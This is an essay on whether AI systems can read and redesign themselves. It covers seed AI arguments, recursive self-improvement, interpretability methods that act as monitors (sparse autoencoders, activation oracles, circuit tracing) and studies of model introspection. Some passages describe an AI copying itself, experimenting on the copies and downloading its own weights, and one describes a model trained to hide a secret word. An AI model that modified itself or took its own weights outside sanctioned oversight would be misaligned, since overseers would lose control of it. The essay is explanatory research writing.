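The Game of Life, a simulation on a grid of square cells, illustrates this gap. Each cell is alive or dead. At each step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. Nothing in these rules is about movement, yet a pattern of five live cells called the glider moves diagonally across an empty grid forever. People discovered it by running the game. Someone who wanted a faster glider could read the rules and still have little idea which ones to change.

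A mind of this kind could know every rule its parts followed and still be unable to predict how a change would affect its thinking. Bland's nine-number network has a mild form of this problem. Sotala says the gap Loosemore describes would slow self-improvement but not prevent it, because a mind could still explore related architectures systematically.

In 2010, Salamon, Rayhawk and Kramár raised the question of the "intelligibility of intelligence": whether a compact theory, like the theory of relativity, could express the core of general intelligence, or whether intelligence is more like a Swiss army knife, a collection of incremental solutions and special tricks. Sotala concludes that if intelligence is generally unintelligible, improving minds might be difficult and slow.

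In an editable design, Loosemore's gap threatens the ability to foresee the effects of a change, whereas the Swiss army knife problem limits how much a foreseeable change is worth. A mind made of special tricks might be easy to understand in every part, and a change to one part might do exactly what its designer expected. But the gain would stay with that part, just as a better corkscrew doesn't help anyone make better scissors.

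The economist Robin Hanson had made a similar case in 2008, in a debate with Yudkowsky on the blog they both wrote for at the time. He thought intelligence was made up of many small pieces, much of it accumulated knowledge, and doubted that a few deep insights could transform it. He asked readers to imagine an investment pitch from a company called UberTool, which believes its tools are so good at improving one another that it plans to keep the process to itself until it can suddenly enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that UberTool had even a tiny chance of success. Firms have long used tools to make better tools without taking over the world, so a system's ability to improve itself isn't enough to show that it will leave everyone else behind.

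Later AI research fits Hanson's view of where progress comes from, though that doesn't mean progress will be slow. Genewein and colleagues report estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance has fallen about threefold a year over the last decade. They attribute this largely to many accumulated incremental changes, and much less to breakthroughs. At that rate, the computing power needed for the same result falls by a factor of about 240 in five years.

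A whole field of researchers found those changes, as Hanson would expect. But a digital mind might be good at finding small improvements simply because it could be copied many times. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that keeping up Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips, takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. They think somebody with artificial researchers could increase their number about 20-fold within hours by taking computers off other work, or within weeks by installing new ones.

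Yudkowsky still expects intelligence to be understandable. In the online material for their 2025 book, he and Soares answer the question *Is intelligence understandable in principle?* with "Probably". They compare it with life before biochemistry, when people doubted that anyone could understand what makes flesh alive, and mention that researchers have worked out how one small neural network does addition. In *Intelligence Isn’t Ineffable* they argue that claims of ineffability have a very poor record in science, but grant that recent decades of research show intelligence isn't easy to understand. This is a reasonable answer to someone who thinks a science of intelligence is impossible, but it leaves open whether that science will arrive before the first very capable digital minds, which might have to do without it.

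### From reading a design to trying changes

A mind that doesn't understand itself can still make changes and test the results. Sotala's survey describes how an AI or an upload could create thousands or even millions of copies of itself, modify each one differently, test them all, and delete those whose changes proved harmful or useless. Because some modifications might cause problems only much later, he suggests intensive tests over an extended period. The survey also presents formal proofs of what a change would do as an alternative to understanding.

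Muehlhauser and Salamon listed "editability" separately, with an emulated brain as their main example. They suggested experimenters could make chosen groups of simulated neurons more or less excitable and see whether the emulation performed better. They added that a modular, transparent AI might be even easier to edit, possibly through its source code. They therefore kept the older idea only for AIs with that kind of design.

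Bostrom's item of the same name, as AI Impacts reproduces it, doesn't mention source code or transparency. It begins: "It is easier to experiment with parameter variations in software than in neural wetware." Its only example is a whole brain emulation, in which researchers could add neurons to a particular area of the cortex or change how excitable the neurons there are. Bostrom notes that such experiments would be much harder in living brains.

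Such an experiment might start with two identical copies of the emulation. The experimenter raises the excitability of one area in one copy by 5%, gives both copies the same tests, and compares the results. If the altered copy does worse, the experimenter deletes it and has lost only the computing time. A living brain has no identical copy to compare it with, and the experimenter can't restore it to its earlier state. The experiment works even if nobody can say what the neurons in that area are doing, and in that respect it resembles raising a threshold in Bland's network to see which rule comes out.

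This claim is more secure than the one Yudkowsky made in 2002, but also smaller. Trials can test only the changes that somebody thinks of trying, and the number of possible changes grows very quickly with the number of parts changed at once. Suppose the experimenter divides a simulated cortex into 100 areas and can raise, lower or leave alone the excitability of each. Testing every change to a single area takes 200 trials, and testing every change to a pair of areas takes 19,800 more. Changes to three areas at once would need nearly 1.3 million, about the scale of Sotala's millions of copies, and there are 3¹⁰⁰ (about 5 × 10⁴⁷) possible settings altogether. Some idea of what the areas do would still be very useful for choosing which changes to try.

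Who does the editing also changed. In the seed AI argument, a mind reads and edits its own design. In Bostrom's example, "one" could be anyone with access to the emulation, including a company that owns the computer it runs on. Easy editing is clearly useful to that company, but whether it is an advantage to the emulated person depends on who decides which changes to keep.

Two of Bostrom's other items preserve parts of the 2002 argument without requiring a mind to read itself. He suggests that an artificial mind could have specialised machinery for engineering, computer programming or business strategy, comparable to the machinery that makes seeing feel effortless to people. This is close to Yudkowsky's sense for code, but the mind would use it to look at the world rather than at itself. Bostrom also thinks digital minds could acquire memories and skills by swapping data files, if they store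 them in standardised formats. He doesn't expect this to be easy between every pair of machine intelligences, and he rules it out for the first generation of whole brain emulations. The computer could read the files, but one mind's files would be meaningless to another.

### Known code in the DeepMind report

Genewein and colleagues put more weight on code than Bostrom did. They suggest that the most distinctive characteristic of AI may be that "we know its full algorithmic description, that is, its code". They conclude from this that the same AI can run on any sufficiently powerful digital computer, that it can speed up, slow down or stop for as long as necessary, and that its program and memory can be copied perfectly. They do not conclude, as the seed AI papers might lead one to expect, that an AI could therefore understand and redesign itself. None of the abilities they list requires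 anyone to read the code.

Their table of advantages is meant to cover only properties that grow with more computing power or better hardware, in ways that biological intelligence can't match. It includes the speed at which an AI takes in and produces information, its thinking speed, the size of its working memory, its capacity to memorise, its ability to move between computers, exact copying, and high-bandwidth sharing of experience. Leaving out introspection and editing therefore isn't a rejection of them. A faster chip speeds up an AI's thinking without making its weights any more readable, so introspective access wouldn't qualify even if AIs had it.

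Genewein and colleagues return to editing when they discuss recursive self-improvement, which they divide into three mechanisms by analogy with human evolution. "Genetic" improvement changes the instructions for building an AI, such as its code, its architecture and the design of its chips. "Memetic" improvement reuses the products of earlier thinking, including software tools, proofs, notes and text for training the next model. In "cooperative" improvement, AIs specialise and divide up the work, which frees resources to reinvest. Genewein and colleagues write that AIs, unlike humans, have "fine-grained and rapid access" to modifying their own setup. They think genetic change could therefore play a much larger role for AIs than it has in human intelligence since *Homo sapiens* appeared.

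That access covers code and blueprints, the parts of an AI that people can already read. What a network learns depends on its training data, so it falls mainly under the memetic mechanism, where improvement doesn't require anyone to read the result. Their example is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that reached superhuman play at chess, shogi and Go while its basic design stayed fixed. Its neural network guided a search for good moves, training taught the network what the search had found, and the improved network guided a better search. This cycle doesn't require AlphaZero or anyone else to know what the network's weights mean.

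In a footnote, Genewein and colleagues say that the "self" in "recursive self-improvement" is purely structural, meaning that the process refers back to itself, and that "auto-improvement" would do equally well. For Yudkowsky in 2002, the self was a mind that knew how it worked. Genewein and colleagues note that a Gödel machine, which uses proofs about its own rewrites, requires complete self-knowledge. But they single out evaluation as one of the most plausible practical barriers. If nobody can devise good enough tests quickly enough, an improving system may stall or get worse because there is no way to tell which changes are improvements.

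### Grown, not crafted

By 2025 Yudkowsky was describing AIs made in nearly the opposite way to a seed AI. The second chapter of his book with Nate Soares is titled "Grown, Not Crafted", and the two write that engineers understand the process that produces a modern AI but little of what goes on inside the result. Researchers set out in the mid-1950s to understand intelligence well enough to build it by hand, but that work stalled. Eventually computers became powerful enough for training to produce capable AIs without anyone understanding the thinking that developed inside them.

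Yudkowsky and Soares compare an AI's weights to a baby's genome. In their example, a woman wonders whether a child of hers would grow up happy and kind, and a man offers her the baby's complete genome. She replies that she would learn nothing from three billion inscrutable letters. Yudkowsky and Soares say that engineers can likewise see an AI's weights, but nobody can tell from them how well the AI will play chess without running it. They think biologists know far more about how DNA leads to adult traits than engineers know about how weights lead to behaviour.

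Genewein and colleagues also compare part of an AI to DNA, but they mean its source code. The two comparisons are compatible, and they show how easily the word "design" can shift from meaning an AI's code to meaning its weights.

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, gives a similar account. He cites his co-founder Chris Olah's remark that generative AI systems are "grown more than they are built", and compares the process to growing a plant or a colony of bacteria, where people set the conditions but can't predict the exact structure that emerges.

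Yet the first chapter of Yudkowsky and Soares's book still lists "self-experimentation and self-rewriting capabilities". An AI could copy its mind, experiment on the copies, and restore the original from a backup if necessary. It could build slightly different versions of itself to see whether they did better. It could also graft new computational processes into its mind far more easily than people can connect computers to neurons. The first two methods need copying and a good test. Grafting also requires someone to know where the new process should connect, but that is much less than understanding the whole mind. Yudkowsky and Soares mention self-understanding only when they sum up the list, where they imagine minds "analyzing and understanding and ultimately improving themselves".

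Digital minds with these advantages are still hypothetical. Yudkowsky and Soares introduce their list as a few of the advantages that machines have "in the limits of technology", and say that the endpoint is easier to predict than the path. Because the list describes that endpoint, it is consistent with their account of current AIs. For the same reason, the opacity of today's networks is no evidence against the claim, and the claim gives no reason to think that these networks can redesign themselves.

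Their case for superintelligence does not depend on self-rewriting either. In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, another part of the online material, they describe minds that think tens of thousands of times faster than people, never sleep, copy themselves and exchange experiences. They argue that strong superiority on one or two dimensions may be enough for a decisive advantage.

AISafety.info, a website that introduces readers to the risks of advanced AI, includes easier self-modification in its own list of digital minds' advantages. It acknowledges that interpretability is a problem for self-modification in current systems, but says some kinds of self-modification don't require it. It also suggests that an AI could learn to understand its own workings or build a more interpretable system. An AI that built such a system would be making a successor and could remain opaque to itself.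 It would also have to design a mind that could be read from the start, the job Yudkowsky gave to human programmers in 2002.

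## Reading one's own design: from source code to learned weights

If a company gave one of its language models a tool for opening the files it runs from, the model would find a program short enough to read in one go and a list of numbers far too long to read.

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, in *microgpt*, fits everything needed to train and run a small language model into 200 lines of Python. "Everything else is just efficiency," he writes. The program learns from about 32,000 first names and then makes up new ones, such as "vialan" and "karia". *nanoGPT*, his program for larger models, has about 300 lines of code for the network and another 300 for training, which is enough to reproduce the 124-million-weight version of GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019.

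Karpathy's 200 lines define a network with only 4,192 weights, but someone could make it thousands of times larger by changing settings such as the number of layers, without adding a line. The code shows what each block of weights is for. For example, 1,024 weights belong to attention, the step in which the network combines information from earlier letters with the current one. Which earlier letters count, however, depends on the trained values. Karpathy gives the example that at the second "m" of "emma" the network "might" look for recent vowels, but nobody can tell from the code alone whether it does.

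Language models read text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a large context (the text a model can take in at once) holds about a million of them. At one token per weight, a model with a trillion weights would need a million full contexts to read itself once. The actual number would be higher, because a weight like −0.0173 usually takes several tokens. By comparison, six hundred lines of source code, at perhaps ten tokens a line, would take up less than 1% of one context.

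A model that can write programs doesn't have to read its weights one by one, so their number alone doesn't make them unreadable. It could write a program that searches the weights for patterns, or one that changes a weight and runs the network again. Human researchers study weights in much the same way.

In ordinary use, though, a language model has no such tool. It receives a prompt, which may include instructions from the company deploying it, and any documents and tool results its scaffold supplies. Some of those documents may be about the model, and it may also have learned about language models in general from its training data. Its input doesn't normally include its weights, even though they affect every word it writes. However, a model with internet access could download a copy of its weights if its developer has published them.

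### How a program can contain its own description

There might seem to be a logical obstacle to complete self-knowledge. A program that contained its own full text would need room for that text as well as for the rest of itself, and the text would have to contain a further copy, and so on. Programmers avoid this regress with quines, which are programs that print their own text without opening any file. Here is one in Python:

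`c = 'c = %r; print(c %% c)'; print(c % c)`

The first half stores a template as `c`. The second half inserts the template into itself at `%r`, adds quotation marks, turns the double percent sign into a single one, and prints the result, which is the whole line. The line needs only one copy of the template because it uses that copy twice.

John von Neumann, a founder of computer science, used the same arrangement in the 1940s when he asked how a machine could build a copy of itself from loose parts. His imaginary machine carries a blueprint. One component follows the blueprint to build a new machine, another copies the blueprint without interpreting it, and a controller then attaches the copy to the new machine.

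The logician Stephen Kleene had already published the general result, his recursion theorem, in 1938. Let *f* be any procedure that takes the text of a program, always finishes, and produces the text of another program. Kleene proved that there is a program *e* that behaves exactly like the program *f*(*e*). If *f* turns any text *x* into a program that does some job with access to *x*, then *e* does that job with access to its own text.

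To prove this, let *d*(*u*) be a program that runs program *u* on *u*'s own text and then runs the program that *u* outputs. Let *v* be a program that takes any text *u* and outputs *f*(*d*(*u*)). Now let *e* be *d*(*v*). By the definition of *d*, *e* runs *v* on *v*'s own text to get *f*(*d*(*v*)), and then runs the result. Since *d*(*v*) is *e*, *e* runs *f*(*e*).

Software can usually get its own text more easily, by opening the file through the operating system, but the theorem shows that it could have the text even without that help. The quine, though, prints its line without working out what the line does. Rice's theorem shows that no general method can decide from a program's text whether its behaviour has a given property, unless every program has the property or none does. Programmers can still understand a great many particular programs.

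### The introspection threshold

In the preprint *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) use Kleene's theorem to analyse recursive self-improvement. They begin with a program that simulates its own text for a limited number of steps. The limit is necessary because the theorem only covers procedures that always finish. They then add an evaluator, which scores the simulated run, and a modifier, which uses the score to rewrite the text. The program outputs the rewritten text as its successor.

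They prove that such programs exist and that one can turn itself into any other program through a finite series of changes to itself, including changes to the part that makes the changes. Conversely, any finite, self-contained program that can direct its own modification this completely must contain a description of itself and an interpreter for that description. They also use Rice's theorem to show that no general method can decide whether a modification is an improvement, so they judge changes only by what happens within the limited simulation.

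The programs in these proofs need very little understanding of their own code. In one lemma, the modifier tries every possible string of text in order of length and the evaluator accepts every change, so the program eventually becomes every variant of itself that keeps the same core.

Zhang and colleagues also conjecture that an AI can sustain recursive self-improvement without outside help only if it can simulate its own workings well enough to find and fix its faults. They draw an analogy with von Neumann, who thought that machines below some critical size could only build machines simpler than themselves, while larger ones could build their equals or betters. Their conjecture does not follow from Kleene's theorem.

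As evidence for the threshold, they point out that today's self-improvement loops tend to level off after a few rounds. But they also describe another cause, model collapse, in which models trained on the output of earlier models gradually lose variety. They say this would affect even a system with a perfect model of itself. So the levelling off doesn't show that a lack of self-knowledge is the cause. AlphaZero kept improving without any description of itself, although it never changed its own learning method.

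Zhang and colleagues judge that current language models have only "quasi-introspection", meaning partial and unreliable self-knowledge. They base this on other researchers' experiments with models that report on, predict or correct their own behaviour. They found no established evidence that deployed models can access and control their own weights. They acknowledge that their verdict is an assessment of current systems and doesn't follow from the theorem.

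One of their arguments about weights is weaker. They say that a bare language model could describe itself only approximately, because weights are numbers rather than symbols and rounding errors would build up with each round. This might be true of a network that had to reproduce its weights through its own arithmetic, but stored weights are fixed strings of bits, and an ordinary program can copy two terabytes of them without an error. A model with access to that copy would still have to interpret it.

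### Finding features in the activations

People trying to understand trained networks often start with the activations, because they can compare them across inputs. A single unit often responds to several unrelated things, which complicates the simplest approach of working out what each unit responds to.

A common explanation is superposition, the idea that networks represent more concepts than they have units. For example, two units could represent three concepts by using the activations (1, 0) for dogs, (−0.5, 0.87) for music and (−0.5, −0.87) for rain. The first unit alone can't distinguish music from rain, since its activation is −0.5 for both, but anyone who knew all three patterns could tell which concept was present. If all three concepts came up at once, the activations would cancel to (0, 0), so the scheme works only if most concepts are absent most of the time.

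A sparse autoencoder is a second, much simpler network that researchers train to undo this mixing. It converts each list of activations into a far longer list of "features", then tries to rebuild the original activations from them. Its training penalises both errors in the rebuilt activations and the total strength of the active features, so it learns to represent each input with just a few features. Researchers then try to name each feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly.

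Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied this method to Claude 3 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's commercial models. They trained three autoencoders, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on activations from the middle of the network. The features included one for the Golden Gate Bridge, which also responded to pictures of it, and others for sarcasm and errors in code. They could also change the model's behaviour by raising or lowering particular features.

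Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and these explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, where 0% is the result of always guessing the average activation and 100% is a perfect reconstruction. That left up to about a third of the variance unexplained, and even a small remainder could contain something important. In a sample of 10 million tokens, about 65% of the features in the largest dictionary never became active, compared with 35% in the middle-sized one and 2% in the smallest. An eightfold increase in dictionary size, from 4 million to 34 million features, gave only about four times as many features that were ever active in the sample.

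Templeton and colleagues say that their set of features is incomplete and that they lack rigorous methods for checking whether features capture what the model computes. They also warn against reading too much into features for lying or power-seeking, because a model can know about lies without telling any. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) still describes sparse autoencoders as a valuable tool and includes early work on a new version of them.

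### Putting activations into words

Someone still has to name the features that a sparse autoencoder finds, but a newer approach trains a language model to describe activations directly in words. This is the closest equivalent so far to the codic modality, the sense for code that Yudkowsky wanted to give a seed AI, although it works on activations instead of source code.

*Activation Oracles* (2025) describes language models trained to take another model's activations as input and answer any question about them. In one test, researchers had trained the other model to hint at a secret word without stating it, and the oracle had to find the word. However, *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that activations may contain enough information to reconstruct the surrounding text. An oracle could answer correctly by reconstructing that text and reading it, without learning anything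 about the model's processing.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that describes a model's activations in words and doesn't need questions with known answers. It uses two copies of the model. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation in place of a word and writes a description of it. The second, the reconstructor, tries to recover the activation from the description alone. Training adjusts both copies to make the recovered activation as close as possible to the original.

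At first, a plain copy of the model wrote nonsense when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues fed it an activation, because it had never received one as input. So a network doesn't automatically understand its own activations. The researchers first had to train the copies on summaries of the text that had produced each activation, after which the copies explained between 30% and 40% of the variance. Further training raised this to between 60% and 80% for three Claude models.

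The descriptions have helped researchers find faults. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions referred to the other language well before the model wrote in it, and suggested that the model was treating the user as a non-native speaker of English. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language.

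But the descriptions also include false statements. Given a passage about a historical dynasty, the verbalizer might name a king the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme is usually right even when the details are wrong, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it appears in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens.

A high variance score doesn't rule out this kind of mistake. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) objects that the score compares activations with activations and doesn't measure whether a description is true. If the verbalizer wrote "Louis XIV" for every passage about French history, and the reconstructor learned to turn that into the activations typical of such passages, the score would be good but most of the descriptions would be false.

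Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, therefore tested the method on questions with known answers, using Qwen3-8B, a fairly small open model. They asked Qwen to judge a blogger's age group, the period in which a book was written, or the native language of an essay's author. With nearly all of the 32 phrasings they tried, Qwen did better when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text itself. Its activations evidently contained information that it couldn't state when asked. But Claude Opus 4.8, a much more capable model, was much more accurate from the text alone, so descriptions would have less to add on the same test.

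Bazzani and Mossing improved the method by giving the verbalizer activations from many layers and from earlier parts of the text. They also rewarded true statements and penalised false ones, with another language model as judge. This made the descriptions substantially more accurate, but only when they added the reward in a short final stage of training. When they used it throughout, the descriptions became vague and hedged. Performance on two of the tests also peaked early in training and then declined, even as reconstruction of the activations improved. The training rewards only reconstruction, so details useful to a human reader may gradually give way to others that help the reconstructor more.

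The most discouraging result came from a test in which Qwen answered a multiple-choice question wrongly after seeing a misleading hint. The descriptions had to show whether the hint had caused the mistake, and none of the improvements helped with this. Bazzani and Mossing cite research by Karvonen and colleagues, who found that several methods of reading activations, including this one, were no better than reading the transcript alone at predicting whether a change to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little of the information needed for such predictions. That would make sense, since an activation records what happened on one input, while the weights determine what would happen on others.

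### Tracing circuits

Researchers try to read the weights by looking for circuits, small groups of units and connections that together do a particular task. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) summarises the difficulties in earlier work. Marks and colleagues built circuits from sparse-autoencoder features, but needed thousands of features and hundreds of thousands of connections to explain a model's behaviour. Ameisen and colleagues traced many behaviours in commercial models, but couldn't fully explain why the models attended to some tokens and not others, and needed a separate analysis for each prompt to get a clean circuit.

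Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tried instead to train networks that would be easier to read. After each training step they set all but the largest weights to zero, leaving only about one weight in a thousand in their sparsest networks. A unit with few connections can't easily spread a concept over many others. They trained these networks on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing a single or double quotation mark to close a piece of text. For each task, they found the smallest part of the network that could do it while every other unit stayed fixed at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks of similar overall ability.

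The circuit for quotation marks needs only nine connections. One unit detects a quotation mark, and another detects whether it is single or double. An attention step then finds the mark and copies its type to the point where the quoted text has to end.

Another circuit decides whether to close a list with one square bracket or two by averaging, over all the tokens so far, a signal that marks each opening bracket. Suppose the network writes two brackets if the average is above 0.15. Ten tokens into a simple list with one opening bracket, the average is 0.1, so the network correctly writes one. Ten tokens into a nested list with two opening brackets, the average is 0.2, so it correctly writes two. But 40 tokens into the nested list, the average has fallen to 0.05, so we would expect the network to write one bracket when it should write two.

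Gao and colleagues predicted this mistake from the circuit and then confirmed it. They also made the network write two closing brackets after a simple list by putting a stray opening bracket in an earlier comment. Ordinary networks of similar ability also made the mistake with long lists. In this case, people understood part of a trained network well enough to predict how it would behave on new inputs, which is what legibility requires.

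Gao and colleagues took about a day to work out each of three circuits by hand, and they had picked tasks that looked simple. They also knew from the task where to look. The main parts of the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the researchers think it would be difficult to trace the circuit without examples of the task. A mind searching its own weights for abilities nobody had listed would find the work much harder.

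Sparse networks are easier to read, but Gao and colleagues estimate that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary networks of comparable ability. If that ratio held at larger scales, a model that would normally cost $100 million to train would cost $10 billion to $100 billion. At a given size, a network with more zero weights is easier to read but less capable. Larger networks improve this trade-off, but the researchers had trouble keeping networks readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They don't expect to train the most capable models this way, though they hope to reach about the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model.

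They also trained a sparse network alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate the activations of one into those of the other. When they changed the sparse network's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary network, the ordinary network became much more likely to write the other type. They call this work preliminary and mention the possibility that capable models do complex tasks in ways no simple description could capture.

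### One weight at a time

A more direct test is to ask what a single weight does. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) automated this test for samples of non-zero weights in four networks. They set one weight to zero, ran the network on a body of text, and found where its predictions changed most. They then showed these places to another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, which wrote up to 100 short Python functions. Each function was a guess about where the weight matters, for example "wherever the token is a number from a certain list".

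Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim scored each guess by switching the weight back on only in the places the guess picked out. Suppose the network's average prediction error is 2.000 normally and 2.010 without the weight. If switching the weight on only in the chosen places lowers the error to 2.002, the guess has recovered 80% of the weight's effect. A guess passed if it recovered at least 75% of the effect, switching the weight on only in the remaining places recovered no more than 25%, and the guess picked out no more than half of the text. They then tested the best guess for each weight on new text, because a guess can fit one body of text by luck.

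| Network | Passed on the original text | Passed on new text | Passed reliably across ten samples of new text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse network | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse network trained on simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Ordinary network trained on the same stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary language model | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The results support the idea that sparse training makes weights easier to interpret, since the two networks trained on stories differed only in whether training had forced most weights to zero. Among the weights with the largest effects in the sparse networks, about a quarter passed the strictest test. But even in the best network, 85% of the non-zero weights failed it. A weight that passes is still not fully understood, because the description covers when it matters but not what it contributes. In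 ordinary networks like Pythia, single weights may be the wrong thing to examine, just as single units are, and some researchers are trying to break the weights down into simpler components instead.

A language model wrote the descriptions in this experiment, so AI systems can already help read trained networks. But the method doesn't scale easily. At 100 guesses per weight, a trillion-weight model would need 100 trillion guesses, plus at least one run over the test text for every weight.

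### Wiring diagrams of brains

Brains present the same problem with less complete data. The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists published a nearly complete diagram of their connections in 1986. By 2024 others had mapped the brain of an adult fruit fly, which has about 140,000 neurons, and in 2025 a team published a map of a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex. No one has mapped a whole human brain, which has about 100 times as many synapses as a trillion-weight model has weights.

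These maps are no easier to read than a file of weights. Biologists have used the worm's diagram to trace particular reflexes, such as backing away from a touch on the head, much as Gao and colleagues traced the closing of a list. But decades after its publication, nobody can predict the worm's general behavior from the diagram alone. One reason is that a wiring diagram shows which neurons connect, and gives some indication of how strongly, but doesn't show how each neuron responds to its inputs or how chemicals in the brain alter those responses.

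A neural network's files contain every weight exactly, and its source code specifies what every unit does with its inputs, yet trained networks are still difficult to read. This suggests that better maps of the brain wouldn't be enough to make it legible. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) makes a similar comparison, describing activations as difficult to understand in the same way as neural activity.

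The network is still easy to experiment on, which Bostrom counted as an advantage of software. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim could remove a single weight, run the network on the same text as before, and then put the weight back, leaving the network unchanged.

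## Reporting on one's own processing while it runs

A mind that could observe its own processing and report on it truthfully might not need to test its weights one at a time. People constantly observe and report on their own thinking, or at least believe they do, so human introspection is the obvious benchmark.

Human introspection sets a low standard for comparison. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people often can't observe the causes of their own behaviour. In one of their studies, shoppers judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked directly. Nisbett and Wilson thought that people usually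 answer such questions by applying common beliefs about why people make such choices, so a stranger who shares those beliefs could give the same explanation.

People can also control internal signals that they can't perceive. In neurofeedback, a person watches a display driven by a measurement of their brain activity and learns to change what it shows. In a 2011 experiment by Kazuhisa Shibata and colleagues, volunteers saw a disc that grew when activity in their visual cortex came to resemble the pattern for stripes at a particular angle. They learned to enlarge the disc without knowing what it measured, and afterwards they were better at recognising stripes at that angle. So a language model that can raise or lower one of its activations on request may still have no introspective access to that activation.

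### Two conditions for introspection

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) draws on this research on people to set two conditions for tests of introspection in large language models (LLMs).

One condition is privileged access, which a report lacks if someone could work it out from the input alone. For example, a model might read the sentence "I told my baby I hated her when she cried" and report strong activity in the part of its network that responds to wrongdoing. Even if the report is accurate, it fails the condition because anyone who read the sentence could guess the same.

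The other condition is second-order computation, which means the report must come from a representation about another representation, such as "my answer was a guess". Singh and colleagues describe a rule that would fail this condition. It prints "my activations were altered" whenever the overall size of the activations passes a threshold. The rule has privileged access, because nobody could apply it by reading the input, and it might be right nearly every time. But it responds to the size of the activations without representing that they were altered, as a smoke alarm responds to smoke without any concept of fire. They contrast this with "reflection" in programming languages. An ordinary program uses the values in its memory, while a reflective program can also obtain a description of those values and act on it.

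The alarm and a genuine monitor could give identical reports, so accuracy can't distinguish them. The researchers therefore ask for experiments in which the two would behave differently, together with evidence from inside the network. This standard is deliberately strict. Some philosophers think people know their own minds by inference, much as they know other people's, and a model could introspect in that sense more easily.

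### Models that predict and describe themselves

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested whether a language model has privileged access to facts about itself. They fine-tuned one model to predict its own behaviour and a different model to predict the first one's behaviour from similar data. If the predictions depended only on the training data, the first model should have had no consistent advantage. They also swapped the roles within pairs such as Llama 70B and GPT-4o, so that a difference in general ability couldn't explain the result. Every model predicted its own behaviour better than other models predicted it.

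A model might do this by privately working out the answer it would give, as someone might predict their order at a restaurant by imagining the menu. Singh and colleagues accept that this would be privileged access, but the method doesn't require the model to represent anything about how it reached the answer.

Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025) tested knowledge of language, where researchers can measure a model's internal judgement directly through the probabilities it assigns to sentences. A language model will normally give "the keys are on the table" a higher probability than "the keys is on the table". Song and colleagues found no sign that a model's stated judgements about grammar matched its own probabilities better than they matched those of a nearly identical model. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026), they explain results like Binder's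 by resemblance. Models predict similar models best, and no model is more similar to a given model than itself. A model may therefore predict its own behaviour better than another model can without introspecting.

A third approach is to train a disposition into a model and then ask about it. Plunkett and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make choices using randomly generated priorities, so that a model might, for example, give one product feature three times the weight of another. The models could then report these priorities accurately without seeing any of their own choices, and further training improved the reports. They could not have guessed random numbers from common sense, so they did something that the shoppers could not. Plunkett and colleagues note that the models may have been drawing on stored knowledge about themselves instead of observing their processing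 as it ran. Betley and colleagues found that a model fine-tuned on insecure code could state that it writes insecure code, although nobody had trained it to say so.

Li and colleagues (2025) trained models to explain their own computations, for example by describing what a feature in their activations responds to. They used interpretability methods to produce the correct answers for training. The models generally explained themselves better than other models explained them. But this training can only teach a model to report what interpretability methods can already find. Some internal states may also be harder to describe than others. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) studied which representations a model can put into words, and they argue that these form a "global workspace", a term from theories of consciousness for a shared store that many mental processes can use.

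Without such training, a model's account of its own reasoning can be as wrong as the shoppers' accounts of their choices. When researchers at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described the method taught in schools, adding the units and carrying the 1. But in the circuits they traced, one path estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit.

### When the answer is already in the text

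Ji-An and colleagues (2025) adapted neurofeedback to language models. They had Llama-3.1-8B read short descriptions of actions, some of them unethical, and calculated a score for each from the model's activations. They divided the descriptions into two groups by score, showed the model examples with their group labels, and asked it to label new descriptions. The model did much better than chance, which they took as evidence that it could monitor its own activations.

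Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict some of the same labels using only the numbers that stand for each word before the network does any processing. The classifiers had no access to the model's internal states, yet they matched or beat the model. In another test, the researchers based the labels on an arbitrary direction in the activations, unrelated to the text's meaning. The model could still have succeeded by reading its activations, but its accuracy fell close to what it would have scored by always giving the most common label.

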